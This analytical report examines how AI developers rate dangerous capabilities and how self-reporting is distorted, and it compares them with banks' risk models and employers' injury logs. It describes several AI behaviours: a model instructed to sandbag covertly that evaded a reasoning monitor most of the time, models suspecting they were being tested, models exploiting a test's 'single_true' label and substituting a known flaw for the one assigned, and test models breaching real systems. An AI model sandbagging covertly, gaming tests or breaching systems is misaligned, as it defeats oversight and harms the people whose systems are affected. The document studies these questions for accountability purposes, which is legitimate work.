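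Anthropic has cited outside testing to support its conclusions about AI research for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Such support is stronger evidence when the outside group ran its own tests than when it reviewed the developer's.

### Where honest errors come from

Many of the older tests are saturated, meaning they have become too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones. Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, so the test can't measure how much further the model's ability goes. OpenAI retired two older hacking tests for this reason and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the first table.

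A model's memory of known flaws can inflate its test score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw and used it to take control of the program. This shows hacking knowledge, but not the skill the task was meant to measure.

Test designers make mistakes too. In one OpenAI test, a model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was right in every case, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true." A model that knows this can guess the right answer 20% of the time, well above the 7.6% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored. Astra scored zero. OpenAI has retired the test.

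Many tests are also poor proxies for real harm. OpenAI scored another retired test, on designing DNA sequences, against a computer program's predictions rather than laboratory experiments, so a model could do well by imitating the program's mistakes. One newer test concerns a well-studied human protein, and another concerns viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI chose these subjects because they are safe, but it has to argue that a model that does badly on them would also do badly at designing a pathogen. The thresholds for novices have a similar problem, because answering written questions about laboratory work is different from guiding a beginner through it. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

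A newer source of error is that a model may suspect it is being tested and behave differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic looked for signs of this using tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, Anthropic found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made. Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

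A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which matters most for tests of whether it behaves well. Its suspicion affects a capability score only if it also holds back. To test whether Astra could hold back undetected, OpenAI instructed it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra also had instructions to hide what it was doing, a monitoring program that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same program had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

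Astra held back because it was instructed to, so the experiment is not evidence that it does so unprompted. But OpenAI's rule for models that deliberately underperform only helps if someone notices the underperformance.

### Telling error from weak effort

Readers can't tell what caused a score that is too low from the score alone. Anthropic's 0.21 on the research tasks could have resulted from a software fault that made the model stop early, a poor prompt, a lack of time or a decision not to try very hard. METR's higher score shows that the model could do better, but not why Anthropic's testers got a lower score.

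Outsiders usually can't repeat the test either. Developers rarely give them the helpful-only version, and they keep many biology questions private so that the answers don't end up in training data or help someone build a weapon. After release, the public can test the model only with its safeguards on, so another low score is weak evidence that the developer's result was accurate.

A fuller report helps readers judge the argument, even if they can't repeat the tests. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report presented the available evidence, and it could point to specific flaws in the reasoning. The staff survey had problems with its sample size and wording, and METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

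STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists the details that outsiders need for this kind of review. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with three developers' reports from spring 2025 to find places where better reporting would noticeably help readers. To distinguish an honest mistake from weak effort, an outsider would need a record of the testing itself, including:

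- the exact version of the model, and whether it could refuse;
- the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts, and the rule for combining attempts into a score;
- the test plan, dated before the first run, and every run after that, including those that the testers abandoned;
- results for each task, with refusals marked and a random sample of full transcripts;
- scores at several budgets of time or computing power;
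- the settings that the developer used when it tested the same model for its product launch.

The last two items are probably the most revealing. If the score was still rising when the testers ran out of budget, they had not reached the limit of the model's ability. If a developer gave its model ten attempts and the best tools on the coding tests in its advertising, but one attempt and no tools on a weapons test, it would have trouble blaming the weaker weapons testing on its own lack of skill. A testing mistake that lowered both sets of scores would look much more like an accident.

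Some of this is already public. OpenAI plots Astra's results on one hacking test against the number of tokens used, and Astra's system card has a dated list of changes. One entry corrects scores on a medical test that OpenAI had run with the wrong settings. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its reports, gives only one date for each (13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon), so it doesn't show whether any results have changed. Full transcripts of weapons tests can't be public, but a regulator could hold them, and the EU code already requires developers to send sample transcripts to the AI Office.

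## How developers have acted when a rating was costly

A full record of a developer's tests would let outsiders check its scores, but the developer's burdens come from the rating it bases on those scores. Since 2025, a few developers have had to choose publicly between a lower rating and a higher one that carried more obligations. They usually chose the higher rating, and their critics then accused them of avoiding the obligations that came with it.

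### Biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to upgrade its protections once a model reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic activated the upgraded protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025 without having found that any of its models was dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led a later rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that there was a low risk of a model helping novices make chemical or biological weapons.

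ASL-3 required a good deal of effort from Anthropic. It had to build and update software that blocks dangerous requests, and deal with customers whose harmless requests were also blocked. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate. The company also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make a model harder to steal. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

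OpenAI took a similar step in June 2025. As its models approached its High threshold for biology, it introduced plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security, according to its later announcement of its suspicions about Astra. It had placed o3 just below the threshold that spring, and it went on to treat its GPT-5 series models as High in biology.

Both companies had recently changed their frameworks. OpenAI published its revised version in April 2025, about two months before its announcement. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists revisions on 31 March and 14 May 2025, the second in the month the company activated ASL-3. A revision this late deserves suspicion because a company can meet a standard by narrowing it instead of improving its safeguards, but the revision may also be ordinary preparation for a decision the company expects.

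ASL-3's security requirements were open to interpretation. Karnofsky reports that some people believed they covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access to a model, while others believed they didn't. He thinks meeting the broader reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic could probably have met the narrower one even without its limits on outgoing data. The public learned that Anthropic had adopted ASL-3, but people who had followed the policy closely could disagree about how much security that meant.

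### Anthropic's more expensive thresholds

Crossing Anthropic's next thresholds, for more advanced weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, could have disrupted the company's work far more. Karnofsky understood these thresholds to require protection against state-backed thieves, and thought Anthropic could achieve that soon enough only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross these thresholds within two years.

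Karnofsky writes that this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

This is the closest thing to direct testimony that a threshold that is burdensome to cross can distort a developer's judgement. Karnofsky had spent about a year pushing for a less rigid policy and so had a reason to emphasise the pressure, though the admission did not flatter Anthropic. The assurance that nobody gave in to the pressure is weaker evidence, because Karnofsky helped run the policy.

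On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company mainly argued that it would fall behind less careful developers if it slowed down alone. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a costly threshold.

The new policy also replaced two thresholds for AI research with one. Under the old policy, a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job would have reached the lower threshold, and Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A model reaches the remaining threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap if that happens.

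In their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They preferred an honest statement of what it would do to a promise it wouldn't keep, but noted that its new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The first results were mixed. Anthropic's risk report from the same month was the one whose conclusion about AI research METR later found inadequately supported. Staff may have done much of the work on that report under the old policy, so it is a poor test of whether reports improve when a rating has less serious consequences for the developer.

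### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) attributes the rating to doubt about whether the model had reached that level. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

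OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could have argued that the model was still below the threshold. It rated the model High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The evidence separating GPT-5.3-Codex from GPT-5.2-Codex was thin in places. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the test OpenAI used for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about one of the 34 problems OpenAI ran. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, but with results this close, a developer could defend either rating.

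The High rating delayed part of the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could immediately use the model for everyday programming. OpenAI held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and put the riskiest security work behind extra safeguards, including a programme for vetted professionals.

The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI's framework also called for at that rating. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the developer or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). If the accusation was right, OpenAI had broken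 its own framework and could face fines under SB 53.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model.

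Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had scored higher than any other model in tests of completing tasks independently. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and that it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

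Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points to wording in the system card that hurts OpenAI's defence. The introduction refers to activating the safeguards associated with a High rating, but OpenAI concedes on a later page that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher wrote the article on behalf of the Midas Project, so it presents the accuser's case.

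OpenAI was unsure how well the model could hack, so it assumed the worst. It was also unsure about the model's autonomy, and had no reliable test for that either, but it did not make the same assumption. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### GPT-5.6 and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and rated it High in cybersecurity. That month, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model breached Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Some safety experts thought the breach proved that at least one of the models was Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

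Nolan (2026) collected their views in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*. Calvin thought the unreleased model very much appeared to meet the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported a Critical rating. But Johnston also thought OpenAI could argue against that rating, because one route to it requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels," and the breach may not have involved the most severe kind.

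OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but it promised a technical report once it had completed a review with outside advisers. The breach also raised doubts about OpenAI's earlier defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, because the models involved had reportedly worked independently for days. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

On 7 August OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not rate the unreleased model separately in that announcement, and said only that the model was not Astra.

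Later tests reported in Astra's system card support the decision to rate Sol below Astra. Sol solved 34 challenges in Irregular's main test, and Astra solved 86. In another test, on working out how programs function without seeing their source code, Sol solved 68.7% of the problems within four attempts and Astra solved 99.2%. But these results are not evidence about the unreleased model.

This is probably the best candidate for a case in which a developer kept a rating too low. A Critical rating would have triggered the promised halt, the evidence was a real attack, and OpenAI avoided the question. But a single breach doesn't show that a model can defeat many hardened systems, and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target is debatable. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the breach, so it accepted part of the burden of a Critical rating without assigning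 one.

### Astra and the promise to halt

Thirteen days after Nolan's article, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution."

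OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI's promise to halt therefore arguably did not yet apply.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and formally rated Astra Critical four days later. By then it had safeguards that it considered sufficient for release, and it reported no further halt because of the rating. OpenAI had acted early on its suspicion, as a cautious developer should. But a developer that decides when a rating becomes final can also delay it until it would no longer hold up training or release.

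The table lists the main burdens on OpenAI in this period and the causes it gave for them.

| Burden | Cause, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some advanced training, including some of Astra's | The breach |
| Largest training run on hold until 28 August | The breach and the Astra finding |
| Astra work on hold until it met the strictest security rules | The Astra finding |
| Monitoring whenever OpenAI's own systems ran Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | The Astra finding |
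| Encryption of Astra's saved versions, and alignment tests that a version had to pass before staff could use it | The Astra finding |
| Monitoring of customers' use of Astra with tools | Astra's abilities and what OpenAI learned from using it internally |
| Access to advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers | Astra's abilities |

Some of the burden fell on customers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system flags an action by Astra as possibly unauthorised, ChatGPT users may have to review it before the task continues. For API customers, the task stops. OpenAI wrote that monitoring customers' use had a "significant compute cost."

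OpenAI has not published a cost for any of this, and it had not announced a planned release date for Astra against which to measure the delay. It released GPT-5.6 in July and Astra on 3 September, so the delay was probably a matter of weeks. OpenAI seems to have lost some research time, a lot of computing power and some business from security professionals because of the Critical rating, but the rating did not keep the model off the market for long.

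### The risk tiers that OpenAI left out

Eleven days after the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the accusation rests on a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk. Each tier would require certain safeguards.

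OpenAI assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September, and instead rated all three under its older Preparedness Framework. It told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements.

This reply works fairly well for hacking and weapons, because the Preparedness Framework covers both and OpenAI published detailed results. It works less well for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. OpenAI did publish relevant evidence, including extensive tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But readers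 can't tell which tier these results imply, so they can't tell which safeguards OpenAI had promised.

The omission looks more like a failure to follow a procedure than an attempt to hide a dangerous capability, since OpenAI had just given Astra its highest hacking rating. But it complicates the legal position, because OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical appears in the other document and may not be legally binding if the Frontier Governance Framework is the company's only framework under SB 53.

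Anthropic also has two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework written to satisfy SB 53 and a more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy that remains voluntary. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published the framework shortly before the law took effect, and that it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A developer that writes its legal commitments this way can report a high tier with few legal consequences. That may make its report more candid, but the law then does little to make it act on what it finds.

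### Narrow readings at xAI and Google

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for programming. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time.

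The test measures a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, but the case is still useful because the rule left so little room for judgement. xAI did not dispute the score but decided that the rule covered fewer models than its wording suggested. The 49% is harder to interpret because xAI may have made the model more honest in response to the rule, which is the purpose of such a rule, or may have adjusted the model just enough to pass the test.

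Google had promised to run new safety evaluations when an update materially improved a model. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. The spokesperson later said that Google had done additional evaluations and that these confirmed the update was safe.

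A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model since the update. If so, the public had access to it for seven days before Google published an assessment. The inference is plausible, but Gallagher does not report that Google confirmed it.

### One contractor's warning and four announcements

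Developers also differ in how quickly they admit to incidents. During tests run by Irregular in May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and later confirmed that all the breaches were part of the same issue. The Hugging Face breach was a separate incident that happened in July during OpenAI's own testing.

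The public learned about them in stages:

- In late July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches of their own within days.
- In August, the news site The Next Web reported that Irregular's tests were behind incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
- In mid-September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems, and Irregular then linked the four developers' cases publicly.

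The announcements were spread over seven weeks, and in the meantime readers took the early reports for unrelated failures at different companies. Constantin points out that four developers independently losing control of their models would be evidence about AI's abilities, while a single faulty test arrangement is a problem with managing a supplier.

California's reporting duties did not determine how quickly OpenAI disclosed its breach. Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that on 21 August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, although OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed. The change would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Because OpenAI had already disclosed its own breach, the new duty would have burdened it less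 than a rival that had not yet disclosed one.

The four developers heard from the same contractor at about the same time, so this is a better comparison than most. Google's silence fits Dye's explanation of why companies can withhold bad news, since outsiders didn't know that Google had anything to report. But the developers may have needed different amounts of time to investigate and to contact the organisations affected. They also faced embarrassment, not a rating that would have delayed a product.

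### Danger as advertising

Some sceptics worry about the opposite, that developers exaggerate danger to make their products look powerful. This suspicion goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI said that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full. Critics of Anthropic note that several of its warnings in 2026 came around the time of a product launch or its sale of shares. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning in November when it announced that it had delayed training its next model, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

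A developer could easily use a precautionary rating to exaggerate a model's abilities. Outsiders cannot prove that OpenAI could have ruled out a Critical level of ability in August, or that Anthropic could have ruled out a biological risk in 2025. Restricted access can also make a product look more valuable, and OpenAI offers Astra's advanced hacking abilities to approved defenders through a special programme.

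But there was soon more than doubt to support Astra's rating. OpenAI reported the flaws that Astra had found in a browser and an operating system to the organisations that maintain them, which can check whether the flaws are real. Irregular found other flaws, including a severe one in a popular cloud database. OpenAI also spent more on safeguards than it would have spent on a press release.

OpenAI was also selective about which dangers it claimed. It rated Astra below High for speeding up AI research, the ability that would probably excite investors most, and below Critical in biology. A company that wanted only to advertise its model's power might have claimed more. But higher ratings would have required more safeguards, so OpenAI could have chosen the lower ratings to avoid them.

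A developer can also announce a frightening rating, which attracts attention, and then interpret the resulting obligations narrowly, which saves money. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex fits this description, but OpenAI may instead have been unsure about the model's hacking ability and made an honest mistake about its own framework.

### Why motive is hard to establish

None of these cases contains evidence that a developer published a test score it knew to be too low. There is stronger evidence that developers become less candid in interpreting their rules when a rating would hurt them, as with the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's honesty limit. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach may have deserved a higher rating than it got. The 2025 biological ratings and the first rating of GPT-5.3-Codex lean towards caution, or towards exaggeration if one distrusts the companies.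 Astra's final rating had enough evidence behind it that it gives no reason to suspect understatement or exaggeration.

A single announcement of a Critical ability is fair evidence that a developer is not inclined to hide bad results, but it hardly distinguishes candour from self-promotion. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be candid, inclined to hide bad results or eager for publicity. When its tests suggest a Critical ability, a candid developer announces it 90% of the time, a hider 30% and a publicity seeker 95%. After an announcement, the chance that the developer is a hider falls from 33% to 14%, while the chance that it is candid rises to 42% and the chance that it wants publicity rises to 44%.

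OpenAI also announced its doubts about Astra when hiding them would have been unusually risky. The Hugging Face breach had just made headlines, and experts were publicly asking whether OpenAI's models were Critical. If even a developer inclined to hide dangerous capabilities would make the announcement 80% of the time under such scrutiny, the announcement lowers the chance that OpenAI is such a developer only from 33% to 30%.

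Most of these cases involve OpenAI, where largely the same people made the decisions under the same framework, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The sample is also biased toward ratings that developers announced and breaches that had a victim, because the public can examine those. If a developer quietly rated a model below a threshold and nothing went wrong, the case would not appear here.

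## Industries where costs distorted self-reports

Because there are few AI cases, researchers can learn more from industries where companies file thousands of self-reports that can later be checked against a separate record. Banks provide the best evidence of this kind. They estimate their own risk, a higher estimate costs them money, and their later losses show how accurate the estimate was.

### How a bank's risk estimate becomes a cost

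Capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, who bear losses before depositors and lenders do. Banks generally find borrowing cheaper, so they dislike having to hold more capital. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, sets minimum capital levels that rise with the risk of a bank's loans and trades. Its rules have let large banks calculate much of that risk with their own models.

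For trading, the usual measure of risk has been value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one day in 100. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of $100 million, the ten-day figure is √10 times that, or $316 million, and the bank needs about three times the ten-day figure in capital, or $949 million. If it reports $80 million instead, it needs $190 million less capital.

Supervisors check these reports by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank loses more than its reported value-at-risk. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, where it must prove its model is sound and the multiplier rises from three towards four. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, where the multiplier is four and supervisors can stop it using its model.

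This check takes time. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its value-at-risk by 20% will have losses above the reported figure on about 3% of days instead of 1%, or about eight times in a trading year. That would put the bank in the yellow zone, but only after it had held too little capital for months, and in a calm market supervisors might never notice.

### Trading risk when capital is scarce

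Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. They counted exceptions, the days when a bank's trading losses exceeded its own risk estimate. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would have produced, but the rate varied widely over time. It was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013, so the banks seem to have overstated their risk in those years. From 2007 to 2009 it was 1.52.

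Volatile markets could explain the crisis figure even if banks reported honestly. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average, to remove lasting differences in skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, to remove shocks that hit every bank. When a bank's equity relative to its assets was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. If the bank had only taken more risk when it was short of capital, it should have reported a higher value-at-risk, and its losses should not have exceeded that value more often. Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%, though the estimate depends on simplifying assumptions.

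Begley and colleagues also tested an innocent explanation, that banks badly prepared for the crisis might have lost capital just as their models stopped working. They looked at banks close to the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank that expects to stay green has good reason to avoid understating its risk, because a few more exceptions would bring extra scrutiny, while a bank that already expects to be yellow has less to lose. Nothing about the boundary should make a bank's model suddenly worse, yet banks just on the yellow side had 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those just on the green side.

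In this test, only 24 of 445 observations were on the yellow side, and a model that has recently failed several times may keep failing. Other patterns strengthen the case that banks understated their risk. The link between low capital and exceptions was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had the most to gain from understating risk. It was also stronger after a bank's share price fell, when raising new capital was harder. When banks were short of capital, their reported value-at-risk responded less to past market volatility, which suggests they were using their freedom to choose the model's assumptions.

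The effect was largest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In that quarter, a bank with one standard deviation less capital had 4.35 more exceptions, compared with about one more at other times. Begley and colleagues point out a difference in timing that is missing from the theory of self-reporting. A bank that underreports its risk in a crisis saves capital when it is most expensive and faces the penalty later, when capital may be cheaper. A penalty that is large enough in normal times can therefore fail to ensure accurate reports in a crisis, when supervisors most need them.

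### Two estimates for the same borrower

Loans allow a more direct comparison, because banks that lend to the same company should roughly agree on how likely it is to default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) studied loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. These banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices.

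*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the gradual introduction of new bank capital rules in Germany. From 2007, banks could apply to have their capital requirements depend on their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default, and 45 did. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same banks had some loans where a low estimate reduced their capital requirements and others where it did not yet. The table compares the two groups of loans from 2008 to 2012.

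| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated loan defaults only where doing so reduced the capital they had to hold. They also charged more interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

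The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had one loan of each kind in the same year. For the same company, banks' estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected the bank's required capital. Correcting an error of that size on a loan with the median estimate would raise the required capital from 5.19% of the unsecured amount to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

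Banks underestimated default risk most on the loans where a low estimate saved them the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimate saves much more capital on a very safe loan than on a risky one. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their loans, an increase of 76%. The quarter with the lowest estimates accounted for €24.4 billion of this. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates than banks with more capital did for the same company.

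Supervisors had examined and approved these models, which were better than the unapproved ones at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. The underestimates were mainly in new loans. By 2009, estimates were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Banks did not noticeably cut their estimates for existing borrowers after approval, and doing so might have attracted attention. One possible reason for the low estimates is that banks left out unfavourable judgements about a borrower, such as doubts about its management, which supervisors would have had trouble reconstructing.

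Behn and colleagues considered a more innocent explanation, that each bank tended to win borrowers that its own model had overrated. But a bank that sincerely overrated a borrower would probably have charged it less interest, not more. The interest-rate evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers had to infer the rates and could do so for only 11,759 loan records. They think the banks used the discretion that the rules allowed, and do not accuse them of fraud. They also think the banks would have adapted to models written by supervisors.

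### A floor under banks' own models

Supervisors had also noticed that banks with similar businesses calculated very different levels of risk, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Reforms to the Basel III Capital Framework* (2018). The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) acknowledged that many people had lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the peak of the financial crisis. The Committee restricted the use of internal models, raised the lowest default probability that banks could assume, and set a new floor on the results.

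The law firm Shearman's *Basel III Finally Finalized* explains that under this floor, banks can't use their models to cut their risk-based capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Suppose the standard method requires €10 billion of capital and a bank's model gives €6 billion. The bank has to hold €7.25 billion, so it gains nothing by making its model more optimistic. But a bank whose true figure is €9 billion can still lower its requirement by €1.75 billion by understating its risk. The floor also affects honest banks, because a bank whose loans really are safe enough for €6 billion still has to hold €7.25 billion.

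The European Union's new capital rules, which include the floor, have largely applied since January 2025, as Blasig writes in *EU implementation of Basel III reform completed*. The floor started at 50% and will reach 72.5% only in 2030. The UK will apply its version of the rules from January 2027 and plans to phase in the floor fully by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026).

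In March 2026 American regulators proposed going further by abolishing the approaches that let the largest banks use internal models for loans, the law firm Orrick (2026) reports. Banks could still use models for trading, but the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes replacing value-at-risk with a measure that better captures extreme losses. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the central bank should finalise the rules by the end of the year.

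The largest banks face a capital surcharge that depends partly on their size and connections at the end of the year, so they can reduce it by shrinking briefly in December. In the same package, the Federal Reserve proposes using averages over the whole year for some of these measures. It would also set the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so that banks gain less from staying just below a boundary.

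### Injuries missing from employers' logs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many American employers to log work injuries, and recording many injuries can be expensive. Clients may refuse to hire a contractor with a high injury rate, and OSHA has used reported rates to decide which workplaces to inspect. Insurance premiums often rise with a company's compensation claims, which gives the company a reason to discourage workers from reporting injuries. Some companies tie managers' bonuses to the injury rate. Some reward a whole crew for a month without injuries, so a worker who reports one may deprive colleagues of the reward.

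Employers must record an injury that needs medical treatment, but usually not one that needs only first aid. Closing a cut with adhesive strips counts as first aid, while stitches count as medical treatment. In a 2009 report on OSHA's records, the US Government Accountability Office found that over a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed had been asked to provide inadequate treatment that would keep an injury out of the log.

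*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injury logs of 38 contractors at a large construction site with medical claims. The site's owner ran a single insurance programme for the contractors, which provided a separate record of injuries. The logs showed 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year. The claims showed another 10.90 that should have been logged, so the contractors had left out nearly four in five. Contractors whose workers described the company's attitude to safety as poor left out 81% of injuries, compared with 47% where workers described it as good.

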